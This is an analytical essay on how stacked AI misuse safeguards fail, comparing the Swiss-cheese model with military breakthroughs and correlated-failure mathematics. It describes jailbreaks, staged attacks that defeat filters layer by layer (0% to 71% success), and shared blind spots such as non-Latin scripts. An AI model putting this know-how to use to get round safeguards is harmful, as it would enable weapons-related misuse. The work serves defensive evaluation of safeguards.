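# Breakthrough or Swiss cheese: how layered AI misuse safeguards fail under concentrated attack

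## Stacked safeguards and the Swiss-cheese model

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to keep people from using a model to do serious harm. Developers worry most about rare, grave cases, such as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. No single safeguard stops every such request, so developers put several around the same model, and each can block a harmful request or answer on its own. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers together form a stack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI protected Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 this way, and that Google DeepMind had pledged to do the same.

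How much a stack of safeguards protects depends on how its layers fail. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten and the misses are independent, about one request in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Developers and researchers usually picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. A rival model comes from war, where the fall of one position can cause neighbouring positions to fall. The two models lead to different expectations about what happens after an attacker beats the first layer.

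### One request on its way through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. An input filter checks the request first. This filter is usually a classifier, a model smaller than the one it guards, that scores how harmful a piece of text is. If the request scores above a threshold set by the developer, the filter blocks it. Otherwise, the request reaches the second layer, the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter scores the answer before the user receives it and blocks it if the score is above the threshold.

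Some stacks also contain a classifier that takes in the request and the answer together. It has more context, but it is directly exposed to the attacker's wording. McKenzie and colleagues left this kind of classifier out of their experimental stack because text that got past the input filter might get past it as well.

The last layer, account monitoring, is slower. Developers track accounts over many conversations, using automated tools or staff, and can suspend a user who keeps probing for forbidden help. Monitoring cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can limit how many attempts an attacker gets, at least until the attacker opens another account.

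All of these layers also block some harmless requests from ordinary users, such as chemistry students. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones too. McKenzie and colleagues set their filters so that the stack refused 15% of a collection of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. A commercial stack has to be more lenient, so its filters miss more harmful requests than the same filters would at the experimental settings.

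### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work on only one request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can ask the series of questions a real project would raise.

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. That percentage depends on how answers are judged and how many attempts the attack is allowed. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model judge each answer against the original request rather than the disguised version, so a harmless answer to a reworded question did not count. They counted only answers with the highest harmfulness rating as successes. But an attack could try repeatedly. One published method got 40 attempts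 at each request, and a single success was enough.

The success rate also depends on the choice of requests. Against the best stack in these experiments, that method failed on every request in ClearHarm, a set of questions with no innocent use. It succeeded on some requests from StrongREJECT, a broader set in which many questions have both innocent and harmful uses and can be reworded to look benign. An attack designed for layered defences raised the success rate on ClearHarm against the same stack from 0% to 71%. A low success rate may therefore mean that the stack is strong, or only that nobody has yet attacked it in the right way.

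### Reason's slices and holes

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) traces defence in depth, the principle of layering protections, to cybersecurity. The Swiss-cheese model comes from the study of industrial disasters. Its author, the British psychologist James Reason, had begun by studying everyday slips, such as spooning cat food into a teapot. According to *James Reason* (Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues, 2026), he came to the work of two sociologists in the 1980s. Barry Turner had shown that disasters build up over long periods inside organisations, and Charles Perrow held that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are complex and tightly coupled. The model's layers came from nuclear engineering. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in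 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later suggested the cheese.

Reason published the first version of the model in 1990, in his book *Human Error*, and set out the same framework that year in a paper for the Royal Society, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990). The paper starts from the observation that many dangerous technologies had become largely protected against single failures. Accidents in them required several causes at once, each necessary and none sufficient. Together these causes opened what he called a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences.

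The best-known version appeared ten years later in the *British Medical Journal*. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares defensive layers to slices of cheese with many holes, and notes that these holes, unlike those in cheese, continually open, shut and move, which the drawing cannot show. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but a hazard can reach a victim when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

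In Reason's account, holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot's slip or a nurse's breach of procedure, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. Latent conditions arise from the decisions of designers, managers and the writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. Some create difficult working conditions, such as fatigue or time pressure, that provoke errors. Others directly create lasting holes in the defences, for example when nobody trusts an alarm. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for prevention because an organisation can find and fix them before an accident, while the particular slip that triggers one is hard to foresee.

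Reason's numerical evidence came from nuclear power plants. An industry analysis of 180 incident reports from 1983 and 1984 had identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most began in maintenance or in decisions made higher up in the organisation. The figures do not measure how often one cause weakened several defences at once, which matters for calculating how likely a whole stack is to fail.

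His reasoning is more informative on that question than his data. The 1990 paper distinguishes between types, which are general faults, and tokens, which are the many particular weaknesses each fault produces. Deficient training is a type. Its tokens may include excessive workload, ignorance of the system and a poor sense of danger, and they can appear in many places. If one organisation staffs and maintains all the slices, a single bad decision about training or money can open holes in several of them at once. At Chernobyl, the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and they then disabled the remaining defences as the reactor grew unstable. The holes lined up because the same people made them one after another while pursuing the same test, not by chance.

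Strict independence, the assumption that a miss in one layer does not change the chance of a miss in the next, is a later simplification. Reason wrote in 1990 that an isolated act has a vanishingly small chance of penetrating every layer of a well-protected system. That claim covers only isolated acts, though it can easily be read as a product of small probabilities, and the rest of the paper explains why the causes of real disasters are not isolated. The drawings of the model gradually lost this point. A 1993 version had a separate arrow for the direct effect of management decisions on the barriers, which Larouzee and Le Coze connect with Reason's study of accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The 2000 drawing has no such arrow. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarised the model as holes that open and close at random and line up by chance,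 although Reason's own 2000 article had said that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns".

Latent conditions of this kind are easy to find in an AI stack. In the strongest stack that McKenzie and colleagues built, one language model, Gemma 2, served as both the input filter and the output filter, so any blind spot in that model could be a hole in two slices. Commercial pressure can also open holes in several slices. Reason observed that organisations get faster and clearer feedback about production than about safety. A developer hears from annoyed users every day but may never learn of a harmful answer that got through. If it responds by relaxing all its thresholds together, it weakens every filter at once.

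### The critics

Larouzee and Le Coze divide the published criticism into two kinds, the first of which concerns how the model represents causation. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classed it as "complex linear", meaning that it traces an accident along a line of causes. He preferred models in which causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker objected that it treats an organisation as a static set of independent subsystems, which encourages managers to improve each part and neglect the whole. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, called it a new version of the domino model that the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931, and said that it assumes barriers are independent.

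The other kind of criticism is that the model is too vague to use, because it gives investigators no rule for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole. Perneger tested this with a questionnaire and analysed the replies of 85 people working on health-care quality and safety who said they knew the model well. Only 31% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice, although both fit the model. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was new, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the replies still show that people who said they knew the model well understood it differently.

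In the fullest reply to Leveson, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) distinguishes Reason's barriers from a row of dominoes. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, but when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold, so an accident requires every barrier to fail. Hopkins is right on this point, but the confusion has lasted. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still presents the domino and Swiss-cheese models together as "chain-of-event" models. The distinction is central for AI safeguards because the domino model predicts that beating one layer will bring down the next, and the Swiss-cheese model does not.

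The criticism about independence is harder to dismiss. Hopkins writes that a joint failure is exceedingly unlikely if the barriers are independent, but concedes in a footnote that they often are not. He adds that the collapse of one barrier sometimes causes the rest to collapse, but that this "is not the fault of the model". That may be true, but the model is compatible with independent barriers, barriers with a common weakness and barriers that bring each other down, so an engineer cannot use it to predict which of these they will find. Reason himself accepted something close to this. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as saying that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, and that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort. They defend it as a drawing that people from different professions can reason with together, which is a fair defence of a teaching aid but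 does not justify a developer in multiplying miss rates.

AI misuse also differs from Reason's subject in a way that neither side in this debate had cause to discuss. Unlike an industrial hazard, someone attacking a stack looks for holes and can study each refusal before trying again. The holes in Reason's model also move, but a classifier with fixed weights generally gives the same text the same score every time, so a hole in a filter stays where it is until the developer retrains the filter or changes its threshold.

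### The breakthrough picture

In land warfare, a breakthrough occurs when an attacker concentrates force on a narrow sector of a defended line, ruptures it, and then widens the gap. An attacker who spreads the same force along the whole front may fail everywhere. Troops who pass through the gap reach the neighbouring positions from the side or from behind, where the defenders have few guns pointing, and may cut them off from supplies and orders, as happened in France in May 1940. This weakens the neighbouring positions even before anyone fires at them. Applied to AI safeguards, the breakthrough model implies that an attacker should put all available effort into one safeguard, because its fall will make the others easier to beat. In the Swiss-cheese model, by contrast, the failure of one slice doesn't change the holes in the next.

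### Four ways for a stack to fail

"Holes lining up" and "defences collapsing" can each describe at least four different processes. Telling them apart requires the miss rate of each layer, which is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the joint miss rate, which is the share that every layer lets through. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and two filters that each miss 100 of them when tested alone, so each filter has a miss rate of 10%.

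If the two filters fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss. The output filter misses one in ten of the cases that the input filter missed, just as it misses one in ten of the rest. The miss rates therefore multiply, and about 10 of the 1,000 cases get past both filters.

If the filters share a weakness, for example because they use the same underlying model or have the same gaps in their training examples, they miss the same inputs. Perhaps 60 cases now get past both. Each filter tested alone still misses 100, so separate tests do not reveal the shared weakness. Researchers can detect it only by running both filters on every case and comparing the misses. Ordinary records from a working stack are not enough, because when the input filter blocks a request, there is no answer for the output filter to score.

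Staged defeat needs an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defence. The attacker finds a way past each layer in turn and combines the results into one input. The layers themselves do not weaken. Ordinary attacks fail almost completely, while the combined attack often succeeds. McKenzie and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for ordinary attacks and 71% for the combined attack. The successes alone could be mistaken for a shared weakness, because every layer misses each successful attack. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the part of the combined attack aimed at one layer. In a staged defeat, that layer then blocks the attack again, while the parts aimed at the other layers still work. The 71% figure assumes that the attacker can tell which layer stopped a failed attempt, information that a developer can withhold.

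Spread is the domino claim in the strict sense, that the failure of one layer weakens another. For example, if account monitoring relies on alarms from the input filter, an attacker who gets past the filter without raising an alarm also makes the monitoring less likely to notice the account, even though nobody has tampered with the monitoring itself. A high joint miss rate does not establish spread, because a shared weakness also produces one. Establishing spread requires an experiment that makes the first layer fail in one condition and hold in the other, while keeping the inputs to the second layer fixed. Spread occurred only if the second layer missed more attacks when the first layer failed.

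Each kind of failure also calls for a different remedy. Adding layers of the same quality helps a great deal when layers fail independently, but hardly at all when the new layers share the existing layers' weakness. When an attacker has to defeat the layers one by one, each new layer adds a stage to the work. When one layer's failure can spread to another, the developer has to cut the connection between them, for instance by giving the monitoring its own source of information.

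### Beside and behind

The breakthrough picture is about adjacent positions. In war, a position can lie behind the one under attack, as a second trench lies behind the first, or beside it on the same line. An AI system's safeguards can be adjacent in both ways. The model's trained refusal and the output filter lie behind the input filter, since the same request has to pass them next. The defences against requests about biological weapons or cyberattacks lie beside the defence against requests about chemical weapons, since they cover other harm domains in the same system.

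For the position behind, researchers need to measure the next layer's miss rate on the same request. For the position beside, they need the attack success rate in a second domain after an attacker has succeeded in the first. A high success rate in the second domain is alarming, but it does not by itself amount to a breakthrough. A jailbreak developed on chemical questions may work on biological ones because the same filter guards both and had the same hole all along. That would be a shared weakness, and it would count as spread only if the biological defence had become easier to beat than it was before the chemical one fell.

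## Military history and theory: how a breakthrough makes neighbouring defences give way

A position in a defended line depends on its neighbours. Its guns mostly face forward, so the troops on either side have to cover its flanks. Artillery several kilometres back fires on anyone who attacks it, if someone at the front can reach the gunners by telephone or radio. Ammunition comes up a road that other units hold, and the garrison stays partly because it believes the units beside it are staying too. An attacker who breaks through the line beside the position can remove all these supports without attacking it from the front.

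The positions on either side of the gap usually fall first, as some of the attackers turn along the line against them. Others push on to the artillery, whose crews must then defend themselves or leave, so the positions still holding in front lose their supporting fire. As the attackers advance, they cut telephone lines and block roads. The remaining garrisons run short of ammunition, lose contact with their commanders, and hear rumours from retreating men that the enemy is already behind them, so some leave positions that nobody has attacked.

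Defenders try to stop this sequence early by sending in a reserve, troops they have kept out of the line for the purpose. A reserve that arrives late faces more attackers across a wider gap, and may have to advance along roads full of retreating soldiers.

### Sedan, May 1940

Nearly all of this happened within a few days at Sedan, a French town on the river Meuse. The French high command expected the main German attack in Belgium and sent its strongest armies there. It believed a German force would need two weeks to get through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the Meuse, but General Heinz Guderian's armoured divisions reached the river in 57 hours. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* ranks surprise, rather than overwhelming superiority, as the greatest German weapon of the campaign.

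The French 55th Infantry Division defended the river at Sedan. Most of its men were reservists over 30, who had spent more of the spring on construction work than on training. The division had received 422 mines. Many of its bunkers still lacked shutters for their gun ports, and some had no rear doors.

Guderian had fewer guns than the French, 141 against 174, and made up the difference with aircraft. On 13 May German bombers attacked for eight hours, mostly in the central sector. They cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and frightened many gunners away from their guns, though they caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunkers by a direct hit. When the German infantry came, the bunkers were intact but had lost much of the artillery fire that was supposed to protect them.

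Three armoured divisions tried to cross the river that afternoon, and at first two failed. Shellfire stopped the 2nd Panzer Division downstream at Donchery, which was within reach of most of the French artillery. Upstream at Wadelincourt, a French barrage destroyed 81 of the 10th Panzer Division's 96 rubber boats. Only the 1st Panzer Division in the centre, which had most of the air support and had borrowed heavy guns from the other two, got across in strength. Some of its troops then turned west along the far bank, silenced the guns at Bellevue Castle and cleared the riverside bunkers from behind. The 2nd Panzer Division crossed at Donchery that evening.

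Donchery is the clearest example at Sedan of a breakthrough spreading to the next sector. The same attackers failed against the same defenders in the afternoon and succeeded in the evening, after the neighbouring sector had fallen and the guns on that side had stopped firing. The comparison is imperfect because the defenders had also endured several more hours of fighting. Not every crossing depended on the centre. At Wadelincourt, Sergeant Walter Rubarth crossed the river with a party of eleven men who knocked out seven bunkers on their own initiative, and the rest of the battalion followed through the gap.

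Panic did more damage than either crossing. At about seven that evening, a French artillery observer's report, garbled in transmission, started a rumour that German tanks were approaching Bulson, a village behind the front. No German tank crossed the Meuse until about twelve hours later. By the time officers discovered the error, most of the gunners and infantry had abandoned their heavy equipment. In *Defeat and Division* (2022), the historian Douglas Porch cautions against treating this as proof that French soldiers had no will to fight. He argues that panics are common in war and that this one mattered because of its strategic consequences.

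The 55th's collapse led to the loss of the neighbouring 71st Infantry Division. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the 71st's commander moved his headquarters back and lost contact with his troops, who began to flee when they heard that the 55th had collapsed. Many of them left positions that no German had reached, but part of the division had helped to hold up the 10th Panzer Division on 13 May, so the account's claim that the 71st disintegrated by the end of 14 May "without ever seeing action" is exaggerated. Both divisions consisted of poorly trained reservists with too few anti-tank guns, so a strong attack might well have broken the 71st even if the 55th had held. The 55th's collapse explains why the 71st broke when it did, with so little fighting.

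A breakthrough could also spread through a commander's decision. Farther down the Meuse, at Monthermé, French troops had been holding up the 6th Panzer Division. According to Weapons and Warfare, General André Corap of the French Ninth Army was alarmed by the German breakthroughs elsewhere and ordered a withdrawal from the river on the night of 14 May. The 6th Panzer Division then got through.

The French had reserves near enough to intervene. At seven in the evening on 13 May, General Lafontaine, who commanded the 55th, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counter-attack. He ordered the attack nine hours later. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay to a doctrine that called for careful preparation, to poor communications and to roads full of retreating soldiers. The breakthrough itself had caused the last two problems. The leading French tanks reached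 the ridge at Bulson the next morning, a few minutes after German tanks, and only 10 of the 40 French tanks remained after the fight.

A much stronger force, the 3rd Armoured Division, arrived on 14 May, short of fuel and radios. Its corps commander lost confidence that it could attack that day and scattered its tanks in small groups along a 12-mile front. They fought well over the next few days around the village of Stonne, which changed hands 17 times. But the battle there no longer mattered much, because Guderian had left one division to guard the bridgehead and driven west with the other two through almost undefended country. On 20 May German troops reached the English Channel, cutting off the strongest Allied armies, still fighting in Belgium, from their supplies in France.

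### Lanchester's square law

Concentration can defeat a divided defence even when no position weakens its neighbour. A simple model of combat shows how. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Suppose A attackers fight B defenders, and each soldier on either side puts enemies out of action at the same rate k. The attackers then lose kB soldiers per unit of time and the defenders lose kA:

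dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so the difference A² − B² stays the same throughout the fight, which is the square law. Numbers count twice because the larger force inflicts more losses and spreads the losses it takes over more soldiers.

If 60 attackers meet 100 defenders who fight together, the defenders win with 80 soldiers left, since 100² − 60² = 6,400 = 80². If the defenders are instead split into five sectors of 20 and the attackers fight one sector at a time, each sector takes 20² = 400 from the attackers' squared strength, which starts at 60² = 3,600. The first four fights leave about 56.6, 52.9, 49.0 and 44.7 attackers. After the fifth, the attackers have destroyed the whole force and have 40 soldiers left, since 3,600 − 5 × 400 = 1,600 = 40².

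The fall of one sector did not weaken its neighbour. The fifth sector had 20 soldiers of normal strength, like the first, and was even harder for the attackers to take. This pattern is staged defeat, and McKenzie and colleagues' combined attack on an AI stack also follows it.

Spread would need an extra assumption, for example that the fall of the first sector halves the effectiveness of soldiers in the other four because they lose their artillery. Each of those four sectors would then take only 200 from the attackers' total, and the attackers would finish with about 49 soldiers instead of 40. All five sectors fall either way, so their fall alone does not show whether spread occurred.

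The square law depends on the narrow assumptions that every soldier can aim at every enemy in the fight and switches targets as soon as one falls, that nobody retreats or arrives, and that everyone stays equally effective to the end. The worked example also assumes that 80 defenders stand idle while 20 fight. Lanchester's linear law describes the case where each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time and the two sides lose equal numbers. The 60 attackers would then destroy three sectors and have nobody left for the fourth, so concentration would give them no advantage. The example also favours the attackers by treating both sides as equally effective, because defenders usually have cover. If cover made each defender twice as effective, the attackers would beat four sectors and lose to the fifth.

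Historical evidence for Lanchester's square law is mixed. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that it closely fitted American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese side. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes had daily data for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes offensive of 1944, and reported in 2004 that neither the square law nor simple alternatives fitted either battle well. The law is still useful for showing that splitting a defence can weaken it, but it cannot forecast a real battle.

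### Depth, reserves and Kursk

Military defence in depth involves giving ground to gain time as well as adding layers. Troops in forward positions delay the attackers and wear them down, then try to fall back before they are destroyed. As the attackers advance, they reveal where their main effort is and move away from their own artillery and supplies. A mobile reserve then counter-attacks, ideally before the attackers have reorganised.

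Lanchester's arithmetic shows why timing matters. Suppose the same 100 defenders are divided into five sectors of 10 and a reserve of 50. If the reserve reaches the first sector as the attack begins, 60 defenders meet 60 attackers, both forces destroy each other, and the other four sectors remain. If the reserve arrives just after the first sector has fallen, the attackers, having beaten that sector, go on to beat the reserve and the other four sectors, and finish with about 24 soldiers.

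Soviet commanders built a defence of this kind around Kursk in 1943, after months of warning that a German offensive was coming. *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (Glantz, 1986), the standard account, begins with Clausewitz's claim that defence is a stronger form of fighting than attack. According to Glantz, a division at Kursk held a front of six to nine kilometres and arranged its troops five to eight kilometres deep, with nine to twelve anti-tank strongpoints spread through that depth. By comparison, the French 55th Division had held a front of about 20 kilometres until shortly before it was attacked.

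The difference in mines was larger still. The Dupuy Institute's *Mines at Kursk I* (2018) counts at least 291,797 anti-tank and 294,378 anti-personnel mines that the Soviet army laid for the defensive phase. In the south, there were more than 1,600 of each kind per kilometre. Such a defence takes a lot of resources because the defender has to prepare sectors that the attacker may ignore. The Soviet Fortieth Army laid about 130,000 of these mines on a front where no attack came.

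General Hermann Hoth, who commanded the German armoured army in the south, knew that breaking the first line would not be enough. According to Weapons and Warfare, he planned to break through two of the three Soviet belts and then defeat the reserves he expected near Prokhorovka, though he was not confident that his forces could do all of this. They broke through the first two belts. On 12 July the Soviet tank reserves attacked them at Prokhorovka and lost far more tanks than the Germans did, but the German offensive got little further. The next day Hitler decided to stop it, partly because Allied troops had landed in Sicily.

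Warfare History Network attributes the German defeat at Kursk to deep defences that weakened the German armour and mobile reserves that closed the breaches. The Soviets also had more soldiers, tanks and guns, so the battle doesn't show how much depth achieved by itself. It does show that the positions around a front line can hold after it falls, even against skilled attackers who have massed their tanks.

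### A rupture without a victory: spring 1918

In March 1918 the German army broke the British line in France but failed to win. The attack opened with 6,473 guns and 3,532 mortars. By 5 April, the historian Alexander Watson reports in *German Spring Offensives 1918* (2016), the Germans had taken 3,100 square kilometres and 90,000 prisoners but had captured nothing of value. General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the offensive, had set no final territorial objectives and then sent his forces in several directions at once.

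The British supplied much of their front through two railway centres, Amiens and Hazebrouck, and losing them would have weakened positions far from the fighting. A HistoryNet review of a book by the soldier and historian David Zabecki concludes that the Germans would probably have taken both if their commanders had made them objectives. In *The German 1918 Offensives*, Zabecki blames the failure of the first two offensives on this neglect of the railways. The Germans did aim for Hazebrouck in Flanders in April, but Ludendorff again dispersed his attacks and they fell short.

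Success also made the attackers vulnerable. In May an attack that Ludendorff had meant as a diversion went so well that he kept reinforcing it, using five divisions he had reserved for the main attack, according to HistoryNet. The advance created a huge bulge in the line, with exposed flanks. By July the German army had suffered nearly a million casualties and held a front 120 kilometres longer than in March. A French-led counter-attack on 18 July permanently took the initiative from the Germans.

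### Biddle's conditions for a breakthrough

The political scientist Stephen Biddle has tried to explain why some massed attacks end like Sedan and others like Kursk. *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle, 2022) argues that weapons alone do not explain the difference, because quick breakthroughs and slow advances with heavy losses have both occurred throughout the century since 1917. Biddle attributes the difference to how the two sides use their forces. In his account, a clean breakthrough needs both a skilled attacker and a "permissive" opponent, meaning one that has little depth, has kept back no meaningful reserve, and has failed to hide and protect its forward troops. Often those troops also have little motivation to fight.

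He finds that even strong attackers have gained ground only slowly against deep, well-prepared defences with reserves and secure supplies. His examples include Kursk and Operation Goodwood, the British armoured attack in Normandy in 1944. The quick victories he lists, such as France in 1940 and the Sinai in 1967, came against defenders who lacked several of these advantages.

Biddle compares defences held by the same army in Ukraine. In the autumn of 2022, Russia held deep, prepared positions in Kherson with some of its better units, and thinner positions near Kharkiv with weaker ones. Ukraine attacked both. It retook more than 6,000 square kilometres at Kharkiv in under two weeks, but advanced little at Kherson for over a month despite heavy casualties. It gained ground at Kherson in October, helped by Russian supply problems on the west bank of the Dnipro, and took the city in November.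 By the late spring of 2023, Russia had prepared deep defences on the front that Ukraine attacked next, and that offensive failed. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle attributes the failure to the loss of the conditions that had allowed Ukraine's earlier advances.

These comparisons hold the war and most of the weapons constant, so they are more informative than comparing 1940 with 1943. They still do not isolate the effect of depth, because Russia put its better troops behind the deeper defences in 2022. An analyst can count reserves and measure depth before a battle, but often cannot judge motivation until troops run or stay. A theory that includes motivation can therefore explain almost any collapse afterwards. Even so, Biddle's evidence weakens the simple breakthrough picture, in which massing force on one point is enough. Whether the rest of the line gives way depends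 largely on what the defender has put behind that point.

### What software would need

The breakthrough analogy holds for AI misuse safeguards only if at least one of the ways a rupture weakened neighbouring positions has a counterpart in software.

| In war | Counterpart needed in an AI system |
|---|---|
| Attackers reach the next position from its exposed flank | Getting past one safeguard gives access to an input or setting that the next safeguard does not check |
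| The front loses contact with its commanders and guns | A later safeguard depends on warnings from the one that failed |
| A position loses its artillery support or its supplies | Several safeguards draw on one service or one team of reviewers, and the first failure disables or overloads it |
| Troops panic, or a commander orders a needless retreat | After one failure, the model or the developer's staff relax a safeguard that was still working |
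| The reserve arrives late | The developer's account bans and patches come after the attacker has widened the gap |

Any one of the first four mechanisms in the table would be enough for spread in the strict sense. A late reserve does not weaken a neighbouring position by itself, but it gives the other mechanisms time to work. Concentration is not in the table because on its own it produces only staged defeat. The square law does not carry over to software, because sixty attempts at a filter do not protect one another the way sixty soldiers do when they attack together and divide the enemy's fire.

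At Donchery, the 1st Panzer Division could reach the next bunkers because they stood on the same riverbank. The safeguards against chemical and biological requests are software and share no terrain, so the failure of one can affect the other only through a shared component, information that one passes to the other, or the people who run both. A component that both depend on would resemble the railway centre at Amiens more than a neighbouring trench.

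Once a bunker is captured, the troops who follow can walk past it until the defenders retake it. But a filter that misses one request still screens the next, so the attacker has to get past it every time, unless the first success made a lasting change, such as to the conversation the model is answering or the permissions on an account.

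## Probability theory: independent, correlated and spreading failures

A developer who tests two safeguard layers separately learns how often each one misses. Their combined protection also depends on how often both miss the same request, which the developer can calculate from the two miss rates and the correlation between the misses.

### Two layers and their correlation

Score each layer 1 when it misses a harmful request and 0 when it stops one. The average scores are then the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. Multiply the two scores for each request, and the product is 1 only if both layers missed, so its average is the joint miss rate P. Independent layers would give P = p₁p₂. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the excess over that figure, P − p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two scores. A score that equals 1 with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Solving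 for P gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to AI stacks:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, ρ is 0 and 1% of the requests get past both. The square root is 0.09, so if ρ is 0.4, P is 1% plus 3.6%, or 4.6%. The second layer then misses 46% of the requests that got past the first but only 6% of those the first stopped, and its overall miss rate is still 10%. It is still worth having, because it cuts the harmful requests that get through from 10% to 4.6%, though an independent layer would cut them to 1%.

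Correlations are hard to compare across pairs of layers because their possible range depends on the layers' miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.11, at which point no attack gets past both. If one layer misses 1% and the other 10%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that maximum, the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses and so adds no protection, even though a correlation of 0.30 looks mild.

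Correlations between pairs of layers also don't determine how often a larger stack fails. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of requests, and each pair jointly misses 4.6%. The share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%, depending on how much the pairs' shared misses overlap, so it can only be found by testing all three together.

The formula also requires both layers to receive the same input. Researchers often attack each layer with prompts written specially for it, then compare which harmful requests succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this instead measures whether the same requests succeed against each layer when the attacker can reword them each time. One prompt may beat the input filter and another may beat the model's refusal, even if no single prompt beats both.

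### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If n independent layers each had miss rate g, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Setting that equal to the observed P and solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Two layers with 10% miss rates give ln 0.01 / ln 0.1 = 2 if they are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they give ln 0.046 / ln 0.1 ≈ 1.34, so the second layer contributes about a third of what an independent one would.

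When the layers differ in strength, n can exceed 1 even if the weaker layer adds nothing. For the pair with miss rates of 1% and 10% in which the weaker layer adds nothing, the joint miss rate is 1%, the geometric mean is 3.2%, and n is 1.33, almost the same as for the correlated pair at 10%. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each value of n, which is the value n would take if all the other layers also missed everything the strongest layer misses. The floor is 1 for the equal pair and 1.33 for the unequal one, so only the equal pair gains anything from its second layer.

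### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who build redundant machinery have long known that backups fail together. Safety assessments of nuclear plants have repeatedly found that common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components, are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable. The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests a simple model of them. It attributes a fraction β of a component's failures to causes that also disable its backups, and treats the rest as independent. Two components that each fail with probability p then fail together with a probability of roughly

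βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each component fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%, the first term, βp, is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. If failures were independent, both components would fail together once in a million demands, so a common cause behind a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely. A third component would barely help, because adding components shrinks only the second term, and the joint failure rate in this model can't fall below βp.

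Language is one such common cause in AI stacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a request in Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input filter cannot parse the request, an output filter with the same gap will not parse it either.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the rate of common-cause failures from decades of plant records. AI developers have no comparable records. Even if they did, an attacker who found a request that every layer misses would soon make those records out of date by sending it repeatedly.

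### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and a vote among the programs decides the output. They expected separate teams to make different mistakes, so that the programs would fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that language models have revived interest in it by making extra programs easy to write.

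In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, each using radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, where it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests.

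If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed together on about 127 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Some of the shared faults were subtle: four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers, and more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

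None of the programs depended on another's result, so one program's failure could not weaken another. The tenfold excess in joint failures therefore came entirely from weaknesses the programs shared, which shows that the joint failure rate can rise this much even when failures don't spread.

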